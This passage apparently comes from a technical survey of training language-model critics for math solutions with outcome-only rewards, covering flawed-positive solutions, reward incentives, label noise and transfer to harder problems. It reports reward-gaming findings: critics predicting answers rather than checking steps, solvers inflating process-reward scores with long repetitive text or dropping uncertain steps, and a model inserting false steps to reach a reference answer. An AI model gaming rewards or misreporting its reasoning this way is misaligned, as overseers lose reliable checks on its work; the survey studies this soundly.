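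Zhou and colleagues noticed that critics often solved the problem themselves and compared their solution with the one they were judging. They had another model look for mistakes in the critics' own solutions. On hard problems, it found mistakes in 39.1% of the critiques that wrongly rejected a correct solution. The other 60.9% must have some other explanation, unless the judge model missed mistakes.

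Other results don't fit a critic that only compares answers. Tian and colleagues' three solvers gave identical answers to each problem, so such a critic should have treated their solutions alike. After ordinary GRPO, the Qwen critic still rejected 55% of Mistral's correct solutions and 35% of Qwen's. Comparing answers also doesn't easily explain Zhou and colleagues' 17%, because the critic would have to repeat the stronger solver's mistake in most of the other 83% of cases.

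*Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models judge the steps of their own solutions to difficult open-ended problems. A model that approved every step would agree with the human labels as often as its steps were correct. All three agreed more often than that, so they rejected more wrong steps than correct ones. Solving the problem again could have exposed some of those wrong steps, but a second solution wouldn't by itself show which step was wrong.

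Training a critic doesn't necessarily make it a better solver, as Fan and colleagues' control experiment showed for TIPS. *Calibrated Reasoning* (2025) likewise reports that a critic trained from Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning solved 78% of the AIME 2024 problems, compared with 77% before training. Neither result rules out re-solving, because a critic can learn to compare answers more often without getting better at finding them.

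### Knowing the answer doesn't locate the error

Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, tested how far a correct solution helps a model to find the error in a wrong one. They asked models for the first wrong step in solutions that were all wrong, in some cases supplying a full reference solution. In a third version, the model first used the reference to correct the wrong solution with as few changes as possible, then compared the two. On 2,077 solutions from PRM800K, the models named the right step this often:

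| Model | No reference | Reference solution | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3% | 43.7% | 49.4% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 24.1% | 39.5% | 47.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 21.9% | 28.5% | 21.5% |

Even with a complete reference solution, the models missed the error more often than they found it. The reference often uses another method or a different number of steps, so it may have no step to compare with the faulty one. A correction that keeps the solver's method helps more, and re-solving a problem by that method is close to checking the solution.

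Qwen2.5-72B-Math, a model trained to solve math problems, did badly at this. It often left the first mistake in place and added false steps later so that its "correction" still ended in the reference answer. In one such case, it had solved the same problem correctly on its own. Across all the models, Srivatsa and colleagues found only a weak correlation between solving a problem and finding the error in someone else's solution.

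These models weren't trained to give verdicts, and newer ones may do better. But the results make it unlikely that TIPS's critics reached 77.7 and 85.2 on ProcessBench just by comparing answers. They could have learned to re-solve as well as to check, and the ProcessBench scores alone don't show how often they do each.

### Tests that would separate re-solving from checking

A direct test is to move the error and keep the final answer. In the cosine solution, where the mistake is in step 2, suppose we change step 1 to "Cosine repeats every 180°, and 568° − 540° = 28°, so cos 568° = cos 28°" and drop the old step 2. The answer is still 28, but the first error is now in step 1. The table shows what one would expect from this and two other changes:

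| Change | A critic that checks steps | A critic that only compares answers |
|---|---|---|
| Move the error to step 1 and keep the answer | names step 1 instead of step 2 | gives the same verdict and has no reason to change the index |
| Cut the original solution off after step 2 | still rejects step 2 | has no final answer to compare |
| Use problems that the critic can't solve | still finds some errors | rejects right and wrong solutions alike |

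Fan and colleagues didn't run the first test in their experiments with TIPS. It would be most informative if run before and again after training, since an untrained critic may already use both methods.

A similar approach can test for surface cues. *EST-PRM* (2026) rearranges the steps of a solution without breaking the dependencies between them, so that the labels stay the same. A PRM whose scores change must be relying partly on where a step appears. The paper finds that different PRMs have different weaknesses, and that a PRM that performs well on ordinary solutions isn't guaranteed to do so on rearranged ones. Its tests are for PRMs, but researchers could also use them on critics that write out their reasoning.

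### Right verdicts with ungrounded step labels

A critic may use any of these shortcuts to reach its verdict and then fill in step labels to match. For example, it may reject only step 4 of the cosine solution because 28 looks wrong.

This may be what happened to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose step labels got worse during TIPS training while its verdicts improved. Fan and colleagues ran the same training on a related model that had learned to reason at length from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. That model's verdicts and step labels improved together and then leveled off.

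They think the weaker model learned to predict whether a solution would turn out wrong without learning to locate the error. The model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions already tended to work through a solution step by step, so the reward could reinforce good checking. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a comparison of two models that may differ in other ways, and Fan and colleagues don't identify which shortcut the weaker model used.

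Fan and colleagues recommend starting from a model that already reasons well and stopping training when verdict accuracy levels off and the critiques start to shorten. Shorter critiques suggest the critic is skipping checks it no longer needs for its verdict. This stopping rule requires no human step labels, and they report that it limited the damage in their experiments. However, the critic's step labels can start getting worse while its verdicts are still improving, so the rule may stop training too late to keep the best critic. Testing the critic on a small set of solutions with human step labels would show the decline directly.

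Another option is to reward the critic for locating the error as well as for giving the right verdict. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) do this in *OmniVerifier-M1* for a critic that judges whether an image matches a written description. They argue that a critic can easily earn a verdict-only reward by guessing or following superficial patterns.

Zhang and colleagues' critic must also draw a box around the part of the image that is wrong, and a program scores the box by its overlap with the correct one. Scoring boxes worked as well as having a language model grade the critic's written explanation. One critic's benchmark score rose from 0.654 to 0.671 with boxes and to 0.670 with explanations.

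Adding a location term to the verdict reward barely improved verdict accuracy. A critique earns credit for its box only if it has correctly rejected the image, so a critic that accepts nearly everything gets almost no training in finding errors. Zhang and colleagues got better results by making the verdict and the location separate tasks, each with its own reward.

The first-error index is the mathematical equivalent of the box. A program can score it just as easily, but only for solutions that have step labels, and verdict-only training is meant to work without those labels.

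## Right answers with flawed reasoning

Some solutions, called flawed positives, reach the right answer through bad reasoning. If a critic checks every step carefully and rejects one of these solutions for its reasoning, it gets no reward, because the outcome label marks the solution as correct.

### A right answer from the wrong set

A solution printed by Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, shows how this happens. In an AIME 2024 problem, Alice chooses a set A of positive integers. Bob lists every finite nonempty set of positive integers whose largest element belongs to A. His list has 2,024 sets, and the task is to find the sum of the elements of A. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave this solution, shortened here:

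- Step 0: For each element a of A, there are 2^(a−1) − 1 sets whose largest element is a.
- Step 1: If A has n elements, the powers 2^(a−1) must therefore add up to 2,024 + n.
- Step 2: Try A = {1, 2, ..., n}. The powers add up to 1,023 for n = 10 and 2,047 for n = 11.
- Step 3: So n = 10.
- Step 4: 1 + 2 + ... + 10 = 55.

The answer is right by coincidence. Step 0 should not subtract 1, since a set that contains a can't be empty. Step 3 then uses a total of 1,023, about half of the 2,034 that step 1 requires. The correct set is {4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11}, because 8 + 32 + 64 + 128 + 256 + 512 + 1,024 = 2,024, and its elements also add up to 55.

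Other flaws are much milder. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, had four annotators sort the flaws in right-answer solutions by a 4B model trained on final answers:

| Flaw | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked condition | divides by x without ruling out x = 0 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | cancels the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
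| Generalizing from a few cases | tests n = 1, 2 and 3, then claims a rule for all n | 21 |
| "Miracle step" | jumps from invalid steps to the right expression | 21 |
| Unproved assumption | assumes a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters | 18 |
| Error that doesn't affect the answer | gets −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

The miracle steps may come from memory. When the researchers made the model answer without any working, the right answer was among its 64 most likely answers for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of the problems with other kinds of flaw. They suspect the model had seen many of the answers during its original training, but acknowledge that the evidence is only correlational.

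### How common flawed positives are

An early estimate comes from Lewkowycz and colleagues, who built Google's mathematical model Minerva in 2022. They read a sample of its solutions to MATH problems that reached the right answer, and estimated that the reasoning was flawed in 8% of such solutions overall and in 30% at the hardest level.

The share also rises with difficulty in ProcessBench, where experts judged the reasoning:

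| Subset | Solutions with right answers | Flawed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| MATH | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

These solutions come from twelve models of varying strength, so the shares don't describe any one solver.

Larger surveys use a language model as the judge. Ding and colleagues used Qwen3-32B and found flaws in 20% to 40% of the solutions by three models that reached the right answer. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, used Claude and found flaws in 26% of the solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B that did so.

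Model judges can be too strict. When Mang and colleagues compared Gemini-2.5-Pro with human annotators, 93 of the 388 solutions it flagged (24%) were sound according to the annotators, yet they concluded that the model wrongly flags very few solutions. It missed only nine of the 304 solutions that the annotators found flawed.

It's also unclear whether reinforcement learning on final answers reduces flawed reasoning. Ding and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found that the share of right answers with flawed reasoning stayed near 30% while accuracy rose. Ye and colleagues trained the same model and measured only 8% afterward. The two groups used different problems and different judges, and either difference could explain much of the gap.

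Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, let models write up to 256 solutions per problem, used a reward model to choose one, and had people check its reasoning. Sampling more solutions raised accuracy, but the share of right answers stayed higher than the share of sound solutions. Llama-3.1-70B had a higher share of right answers with flawed reasoning than a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model, mainly because it skipped more steps and made more logical errors. The study didn't include models that reason at length before answering.

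Right answers with flawed reasoning affect pass@N most. This measure is the share of problems for which at least one of N attempts gives the right answer. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the model Mang and colleagues trained on final answers got the right answer at least once on 57.9% of the AIME 2024 problems. Gemini accepted the reasoning of at least one attempt on only 26.7% of them, though Gemini was strict, so the true share is probably higher.

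Stronger models also reach right answers through flawed reasoning. Mang and colleagues selected 32 questions that their small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with sound reasoning. They then had people check the correct answers that four leading models of 2025 gave to these questions. The reasoning was flawed in 4 of GPT-5-thinking's 29 correct answers, 8 of Gemini-2.5-Pro's 27, 11 of Claude 4 Sonnet's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. The researchers chose questions that tend to produce this kind of error, so the rates on ordinary problems are presumably lower. o4-mini also tends to leave out steps, which made its reasoning harder to assess.

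### When reporting a flaw costs reward

Suppose a critic finds a flaw in a solution but assigns probability r to the final answer being right. Its expected reward is r for labeling the solution right and 1 − r for labeling it wrong. Reporting the flaw therefore gives a higher expected reward only when r is below one half.

In ProcessBench, where half of the final answers are right, 3% of the flawed GSM8K solutions still reach the right answer, as do 16% of those from MATH, 24% from OlympiadBench and 34% from Omni-MATH. On a similar training set, reporting flaws would earn more reward on average than ignoring them, but the critic would still learn to overlook kinds of flaw that seldom change the answer. For example, if solutions that divide by x without ruling out zero reach the right answer nine times in ten, reporting that flaw earns 0.1 on average and ignoring it earns 0.9.

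The incentive gets worse as the solver improves. Suppose a solver gets 80 of 100 Olympiad problems right, and 52% of its right-answer solutions are flawed, as in Omni-MATH. About 41 flawed solutions then have right answers and 20 have wrong ones, so r averages 67% and the critic does better by not reporting even a typical flaw. A better solver would probably also produce fewer flawed solutions with right answers, which would weaken this effect. Balancing right and wrong answers in the training set also keeps r lower.

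The incentive is even stronger for a critic that can solve the problem itself. If it solves Alice's problem and correctly gets 55, r is close to 1 whatever it finds in the steps.

Training on final-answer labels penalizes a critic for rejecting flawed solutions that reach the right answer. Suppose a training set has 100 solutions, of which 50 have wrong answers, 40 are sound and 10 reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. A faithful critic approves only the 40 sound solutions, so it agrees with 90 of the 100 outcome labels and earns an average reward of 0.90. A critic that perfectly predicts whether the final answer is correct, regardless of the steps, earns 1.00.

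GRPO can severely penalize a single critique. If four of five critiques approve a flawed positive and the fifth reports the flaw, the fifth gets an advantage of −2.0. If all five report it, there is no update. A critic that reliably reports a flaw therefore avoids this penalty, but one that reports it only sometimes will learn to stop reporting it.

### Why this differs from random noise

A reward that is wrong 10% of the time may sound tolerable, and for random errors it often is. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers, explain why. Let p be the chance that the checker rewards an output that doesn't deserve it, and q the chance that it fails to reward one that does. A deserving output then earns 1 − q on average and an undeserving one earns p. The difference between them is

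J = 1 − p − q

With a perfect checker, the difference would be 1, so random errors multiply the learning signal by J. The factor is exactly J if the training program only subtracts the group's mean reward, but dividing by the standard deviation adds another factor.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts that training still improves the model as long as J is positive, only more slowly. At J = 0 the model learns nothing, and below 0 it gets worse. Gupta and Joshi report that results on programming tasks match these predictions, although rewarding wrong outputs does more harm than rejecting right ones at the same J. Random noise can still lower final accuracy when the training budget is fixed. In one study they cite, training collapsed for Llama-3.1-8B when 30% of the rewards were flipped, even though J was 0.4.

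Flawed positives are different because their label errors follow a pattern that a critic can learn. The table compares the two critics from the last example under two kinds of label error. In the first, each label has a 10% chance of being wrong about whether the solution is sound. In the second, only the labels for the ten flawed positives are wrong.

| Critic | Random errors | Errors on flawed positives |
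|---|---|---|
| Approves only sound solutions | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Predicts the answer check | 0.82 | 1.00 |

The faithful critic gets the same reward in both cases. No other strategy does better on average when the errors are random, but with flawed positives, a critic gets more reward by ignoring the steps.

Average J is 0.8 in both cases, so it does not reveal this difference. With random errors, J is 1 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.8 for every solution. With flawed positives, it is −1 for the ten flawed solutions and 1 for the other 90. Training then pushes the critic in the wrong direction on exactly the ten solutions where checking the reasoning would add something to checking the answer.

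*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) studies similar patterns in rewards for solvers. The damage depends mainly on how often the wrongly rewarded behavior occurs at the start of training and how closely that behavior matches what the researchers want. Gupta and Joshi describe one of the paper's experiments, in which a checker wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python" and accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%.

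A critic that predicts answers probably wouldn't collapse like this, because its verdicts mostly agree with faithful ones. In the example, it correctly judges the soundness of 90 of the 100 solutions. The more likely result is a limit on how good the critic can become, and its accuracy on outcome labels wouldn't reveal that limit.

### What the verdict means

The penalty also depends on what the prompt asks. For Alice's problem, a faithful critic could give either of these outputs:

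| Question | Faithful output | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Is the whole solution sound? | step 0 wrong, verdict "wrong" | 0 |
| Is the final answer right? | step 0 wrong, verdict "right" | 1 |

When a critic is asked whether a solution is "correct", the word could mean that the final answer is right or that the reasoning is sound. Ding and colleagues use this question in one of their prompts, with labels based on whether the reasoning is sound. Training on the same prompt with outcome labels would teach a critic that "correct" means having the right answer.

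TIPS uses the second question, so the critic can flag step 0 without losing reward. But flagging it earns no extra reward, because a critique that approves every step and the final answer also earns 1.

Training may still indirectly penalize the critic for flagging the step. A critic that has just called a step wrong is probably more likely to reject the final answer, and on a flawed positive that verdict gets a reward of 0. Training could teach the critic to judge the final answer separately from the steps, which would be harmless, or to find fewer flaws. Fan and colleagues' overall ProcessBench score can't distinguish these outcomes. Accuracy on the 521 flawed positives alone would be more informative.

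Some newer test sets assess the final answer and the reasoning separately. *PRIME* (2026), a benchmark unrelated to the training method of the same name, requires one judgment of the final result and another of the whole answer, and includes a set of correct results with flawed derivations. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) labels the answer and the first error separately in 237 solutions. Of the 154 with correct answers, 24 (16%) contain an error. Researchers can use such labels to score both judgments, but outcome labels alone can train only the judgment of the final answer.

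### Dropping suspicious solutions

The simplest remedy is to leave solutions with right answers but flawed reasoning out of the training set. For the automatically labeled version of DeepCritic, Yang and colleagues kept a solution with the right answer only if most continuations from each of its intermediate steps also reached that answer.

This would probably catch the flawed solution to Alice's problem. No set satisfies the equation in step 1, so a model that continues from there can reach 55 only by abandoning the equation or guessing again.

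It would work less well for an example from Ye and colleagues. The task is to find the fewest weighings that will identify a counterfeit among four coins of 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams. The solution first weighs the 1- and 2-gram coins against the 3- and 5-gram coins. That comparison is useless as described, because the two sides should differ even without a counterfeit, but the final answer, 2, is right. Most continuations might well give 2 too, since it is an easy guess.

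The filter needs extra compute to generate the continuations, and it discards some sound solutions that the completer can't finish. Dropping solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning means the critic is no longer penalized for reporting their errors, but it also isn't trained to find them. Yang and colleagues' results reflect their whole labeling method, so they don't show how much this part helped.

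### Training a critic only on right answers

Ding and colleagues instead trained a critic to find flawed positives, which are solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. Every solution in the training set has the right answer, so the critic can't identify the flawed ones by predicting whether the final answer is correct.

Models with 7 to 70 billion parameters wrote the solutions, and Qwen3-32B looked for the first error in each. The researchers kept a solution only if three attempts by Qwen3-32B gave the same result, which left about 85,000. They then used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The critic gets a reward of 1 for correctly judging whether the solution has a flaw and −1 for judging wrongly. If it correctly reports a flaw but names the wrong step, the reward drops by the distance between that step and the labeled error, divided by the number of steps in the solution.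 For example, naming step 5 instead of step 3 in a ten-step solution lowers the reward by 0.2.

The table shows how well the critics detected flawed positives. Precision is the share of reported flaws that are real, and recall is the share of real flaws that the critic reports.

| Critic | Precision | Recall | F1 | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, untrained | 69.4% | 97.9% | 81.2 | 77.1 |
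| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, trained | 87.5% | 91.4% | 89.4 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, the teacher | 85.1% | 90.8% | 87.8 | 82.0 |

The untrained model already found nearly all the flaws, but it also flagged trivial matters, such as unsimplified fractions. Training mainly reduced these false alarms.

These scores aren't comparable with those for TIPS, because the prompt gives the critic the reference answer. This may be why the untrained model scored 77.1 here but only 63.8 in Fan and colleagues' evaluation. The critic also can't be used in this form on problems with no known answer.

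Relying on one teacher is another weakness. Its three attempts can agree on the same mistake, and the student will then learn it.

Ding and colleagues used the finished critic to train solvers. A sound solution with the right answer earns a reward of 1, a right answer with flawed reasoning (a flawed positive) earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −1. GRPO compares each reward with the average for a group of attempts, so it reinforces flawed positives when wrong answers outnumber sound solutions and discourages them once the solver improves enough to reverse that balance. If eight attempts include one sound solution, two flawed positives and five wrong answers, the average reward is −0.5, and training reinforces the flawed positives. With five sound solutions, two flawed positives and one wrong answer, the average is +0.5, and training discourages them.

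A 32B solver's average accuracy over six tests rose from 51.0% with ordinary rewards to 54.8% with the critic. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, the share of right answers that had flawed reasoning fell from 15.5% to 7.1% on AIME 2024, but only from 45.7% to 42.0% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Qwen3-32B had also labeled the critic's training data, so this isn't an independent check. People read 20 right-answer solutions per test from each solver, and the number they found flawed fell from four to two on AIME 2024 and from ten to seven on GPQA-Diamond. These changes are in the same direction as the model's results, but the samples are very small.

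Running the critic added less than 20% to the solver's training time. A finer reward, based on the share of steps before the first error, worked worse, and the solver learned to leave out low-confidence steps.

### Grading with a rubric

Mang and colleagues give the critic a rubric for each problem. Gemini-2.5-Pro writes the rubric, which awards up to ten points for things like checking conditions and justifying the conclusion, whatever method the solver uses. The critic, a 4B model, reads the problem, the rubric and a solution, then gives a score. The researchers trained it on Gemini's scores, first by SFT and then by reinforcement learning with a reward that falls as the critic's score moves away from Gemini's.

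The critic had an F1 of 0.69 at detecting flawed positives, which are solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. A 4B model told which kinds of flaw to look for had an F1 of 0.55, and a process reward model (PRM) had 0.38. Of the solutions the critic gave full marks, 17.6% were flawed.

The researchers then trained one solver on rubric scores and another on final answers. Rubric training raised the share of AIME 2024 problems for which Gemini accepted at least one of 1,024 attempts from 26.7% to 62.6%. It reduced miracle steps from 175 to 50, but errors that don't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118. The researchers attribute this rise to longer solutions, which have more places for small mistakes. In one longer solution, the solver correctly showed that applying a transformation twice returns a point to its starting position, then miscalculated a coordinate while checking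 its answer.

The human labels suggest a smaller improvement. Annotators judged 152 of the answer-trained solver's 403 right-answer solutions to be flawed (38%), compared with 153 of the rubric-trained solver's 457 (33%). The number of sound solutions rose from 251 to 304, which is a worthwhile gain, but the percentage of right-answer solutions with flaws fell only slightly.

Gemini writes the rubrics, scores the training examples and judges most of the results, so its blind spots could affect every stage. The researchers also had to drop problems that Gemini got wrong. They acknowledge that they can't separate the benefit of the rubrics from the benefit of a strong teacher.

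In *Correct Is Not Enough*, Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) reward reasoning for both its rubric score and its usefulness to another model. One model writes the reasoning, and a second, frozen model uses it to write the answer. Half of the reward depends on whether the answer is right. The other half is the rubric score multiplied by how much the reasoning raises the second model's success rate. Average accuracy on four mathematics tests rose from 64.7% to 69.2% for Qwen2.5-7B, but by less than two percentage points for two other models.

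Multiplying the scores means that the quality of the reasoning doesn't affect the reward if the second model would solve the problem anyway. It also means that when reasoning lowers the success rate, better reasoning gets a larger penalty than worse reasoning that lowers it by the same amount. The quality scores also come from a model trained on planted errors, which may differ from real ones.

### Filtering with a process reward model

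Ye and colleagues' method, PROF, keeps the ordinary answer reward but selects which solutions to train on. The solver writes more solutions than it needs, and a PRM scores their steps. PROF keeps the right-answer solutions with the highest average scores. It keeps wrong-answer solutions either at random or by lowest score, and balances the two kinds as far as possible.

To test the filter, the researchers discarded the lower half of the right-answer solutions, which removed 66% of the flawed ones. Discarding half at random would have removed about 50%. Of 1,000 right-answer solutions, 263 would be flawed, and about 90 of those would remain among the 500 kept. The flawed share would fall from 26% to 18%, but the filter would also discard about 327 sound solutions.

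Average accuracy on five mathematics tests nevertheless improved. The last column gives the better of the two versions of PROF:

| Solver | Answer reward only | PRM scores added to the reward | PROF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% |

Adding the PRM's scores directly to the reward lowered accuracy, because the solver learned to get higher scores by writing long, repetitive solutions. PROF reduces this incentive by using the scores only to decide which solutions to keep. However, a version of PROF that chose wrong-answer solutions by their scores lowered the Llama model's accuracy to 22.7%.

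With Claude as the judge, 6% of right answers had flawed reasoning after training with PROF, compared with 8% after ordinary GRPO. PROF takes extra computation because it generates and scores solutions that it then discards. The same filter could clean a critic's training set, but it would need a PRM that can already detect the flaws the critic is supposed to learn to find.

### Adding some human labels

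People can judge whether a solution that reaches the right answer is sound, and the critic's reward can use their judgment instead of the outcome label. They don't need to check the reasoning in solutions with wrong answers, because the outcome label already marks those as wrong.

The number of labels needed follows from the earlier calculation. Suppose people have judged a share h of the right-answer solutions, they agree with the critic about the flaw, and the critic can't tell which solutions they judged. Reporting the flaw then earns 1 − r + rh on average, and approving the solution earns r(1 − h). Reporting pays when

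h > (2r − 1) / 2r

If a flaw leaves the answer right 60% of the time, people must judge about 17% of the right-answer solutions. If it leaves the answer right 90% of the time, they must judge 44%. Giving each human label ten times the normal weight would reduce the 44% to about 8%, but would also multiply the effect of any mistake in those labels.

Cost is the main obstacle. Mang and colleagues paid doctoral students $27.50 an hour and still had to discard a few problems that were too hard for the students or whose solutions they couldn't follow. Annotators also disagree about where an error begins. In an 18-solution trial for *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, pairwise agreement was 0.93 on whether the final answer was right and 0.86 on whether the solution contained an error, but only 0.43 on the exact step. With a small budget, it may therefore be best to ask annotators only whether each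 right-answer solution is sound, since that judgment is more reliable than a step number and is enough to remove the penalty.

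## Transfer from easier to harder problems

A critic trained on problems with checkable answers may do worse when the problems are harder, when a stronger solver wrote the solutions, or when the task is of another kind, such as a proof or a computer program. A critic can handle one of these changes and fail at another, and most experiments make two or three at once.

### Scores by difficulty

ProcessBench's four subsets run from grade-school problems to Olympiad ones, so they give a first idea of how critics cope with harder problems. The F1 scores below come from Fan and colleagues and *RL Tango*:

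| Critic | Training problems | Labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIPS, Qwen3-4B-Thinking | MATH | outcome | 89.5 | 87.7 | 83.5 | 80.0 |
| TIPS, Qwen3-4B-Instruct | MATH | outcome | 84.6 | 82.6 | 74.5 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, untrained | | | 64.8 | 68.7 | 63.6 | 58.1 |
| SCAN, from Qwen3-4B-Instruct | MATH | Monte Carlo | 81.3 | 68.7 | 52.0 | 45.0 |
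| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | MATH | human | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| Tango | Eurus-2 (455,000 problems) | outcome | 53.1 | 48.2 | 37.8 | 36.3 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | not given | not given | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |

From GSM8K to Omni-MATH, scores drop by 9.5 points for TIPS-Thinking, 16.8 for Tango, 36.3 for SCAN and 49.8 for Skywork's PRM. TIPS and Tango write out their reasoning, while the SCAN and Skywork models output only numbers. Of the number-only PRMs that Fan and colleagues list, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B has the smallest drop, at 16.2 points, but it is 18 times the size of the TIPS critics.

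Compared with prompting Qwen3-4B-Instruct, training it with SCAN gains 16.5 points on GSM8K and nothing on MATH, and loses 11.6 points on OlympiadBench and 13.1 on Omni-MATH. Training it with TIPS gains 19.8, 13.9, 10.9 and 10.9 points on the same benchmarks. The benefit of TIPS shrinks on problems harder than most of its training data, but much of it remains. SCAN's losses may not be caused by its Monte Carlo labels, because its PRM also lacks the written reasoning that the prompted model uses.

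Tang and colleagues found a similar pattern with RefCritic, which was also trained without step labels. RefCritic's critiques don't include step numbers, so a second model reads the solution and the critique to identify the rejected step. The version built on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B scored 86.3 on GSM8K, 82.0 on MATH, and 67.6 and 72.3 on the two Olympiad subsets. (The paper seems to have swapped those two column headings for some models, so it isn't clear which score belongs to which subset.) Its average was 77.1, compared with 68.8 for the untrained model. The average for the Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct version rose from 49.7 to 68.0, with gains almost as large on the Olympiad subsets (17 to 18 points) as on GSM8K (20 points). Some of this gain probably comes from SFT on a larger model's critiques before the reinforcement learning.

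### What else changes between the subsets

The drop from GSM8K to Omni-MATH reflects more than difficulty, since untrained Qwen3-4B-Thinking scores higher on Omni-MATH (59.4) than on GSM8K (52.1).

Solutions to harder problems also tend to be longer, which lowers F1 even if no single step is harder to judge. Suppose a critic judges each step correctly 97% of the time, independently of the others. To find an error in the third step, it must get three judgments right, which happens 91% of the time. It approves a correct five-step solution 86% of the time, so its F1 is about 88. If the solutions have ten steps and the errors come in the sixth, the two accuracies fall to 83% and 74%, and F1 falls to about 78. In this example, length alone lowers F1 by 10 points, roughly as much as TIPS-Thinking loses.

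The kinds of error change too. A larger share of the erroneous solutions to Olympiad problems reach the right answer, so the critic cannot detect the error from the answer. The mix of solvers probably also changes, because Zheng and colleagues chose equal numbers of right and wrong answers for most subsets. Wrong answers to grade-school problems come mostly from weak solvers, and right answers to Olympiad problems come mostly from strong ones.

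Some of the training problems may also be as hard as those in the hard subsets. Tango's training problems range up to the International Mathematical Olympiad, and RefCritic's come from a large collection of competition problems. For these two critics, the table shows performance on hard problems but not necessarily transfer from easier ones.

### Training only on easy problems

*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested transfer directly by keeping the hard problems out of the training set. It trained process reward models on the three easiest of the five levels in MATH, then used them on the two hardest. The reward models helped solvers with the hard problems, both by choosing among many solutions and by supplying the reward for reinforcement learning. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) trained critics on grade-school problems and used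 them to choose among solutions to MATH problems, and accuracy rose from 28% to 44.6%. These critics reasoned in writing, but learned to do so through SFT.

Both results are encouraging, but they concern choosing solutions, not locating errors.

Among the critics trained by reinforcement learning on verdicts, TIPS comes closest to a test of whether error location transfers from easier to harder problems. Its training solutions come from SCAN's dataset, which is weighted toward easier problems. But MATH includes some difficult competition problems, and Fan and colleagues didn't split their training data by level. They also didn't train a second critic on Olympiad problems, so we can't tell how much of the remaining gap harder training data would close. A cleaner experiment would be to train two critics on equal numbers of solutions, one on the easy levels and the other on all levels, and compare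 them on Olympiad solutions with expert step labels.

### Code, science and stronger solvers

Tang and colleagues trained RefCritic only on mathematics, so they also tested it on programming problems (LiveCodeBench) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond). In the first four rows, the solver revised the solutions that the critic rejected. In the last two, the solver's final answer came from a vote over up to 16 answers, excluding those the critic rejected.

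| Task | Solver | No critic | Untrained critic | RefCritic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, revised | Qwen2.5-14B | 18.9% | 20.9% | 22.9% |
| Code, revised | R1-distilled 14B | 51.0% | 52.4% | 54.1% |
| Science, revised | Qwen2.5-14B | 19.5% | 19.5% | 20.0% |
| Science, revised | R1-distilled 14B | 58.7% | 57.7% | 59.3% |
| Science, vote | Qwen2.5-14B | 23.3% | 22.7% | 24.3% |
| Science, vote | R1-distilled 14B | 61.6% | 60.6% | 65.1% |

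On code, the untrained critics already produce about half of the gain. On science questions, revision hardly helps, but filtering the stronger solver's votes does. RefCritic therefore seems better at recognizing wrong answers in science than at explaining how to fix them. The Qwen solver's science results are hard to interpret because its score of 19.5% is below the 25% expected from guessing on a four-option test. Many of its answers may have been in a format the checker couldn't read.

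These gains are smaller than the roughly 7 points RefCritic added on AIME 2025. Critique-RL's critic also helped less on university-level questions than on elementary ones, and TIPS gained less on agent tasks than on mathematics.

Tang and colleagues also had the 14B critic judge solutions by stronger models. It raised the accuracy of voting over 32 QwQ-32B solutions per AIME 2025 problem by 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for QwQ-32B's own critiques. The test has only 30 problems, so 1.5 points is less than half a problem, though they averaged over many random draws of solutions. A vote can also improve when the critic removes only the obvious failures, so the gain is weak evidence that the critic catches a strong solver's subtler mistakes.

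### Solutions without an answer to check

*Hard2Verify* tests critics on stronger models' solutions to harder problems. It contains 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 problems from Olympiads held since 2024. The problem is open-ended, usually requiring a proof, in 78.5% of cases, compared with about 10% in ProcessBench. Experts spent more than 500 hours labeling the 1,860 steps. Under the strict grading rules, a step is wrong if it applies a result without justifying it or builds on an earlier mistake.

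Scores for finding the first error, calculated as in ProcessBench, fell sharply on the harder problems. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B dropped from 78.3 on ProcessBench to 37.3, and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct from 58.0 to 2.5. GPT-5 did best, with 69.7. The weaker critics failed because they approved nearly every step. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved a general claim for only one input, and a 36B critic accepted the step without mentioning the gap.

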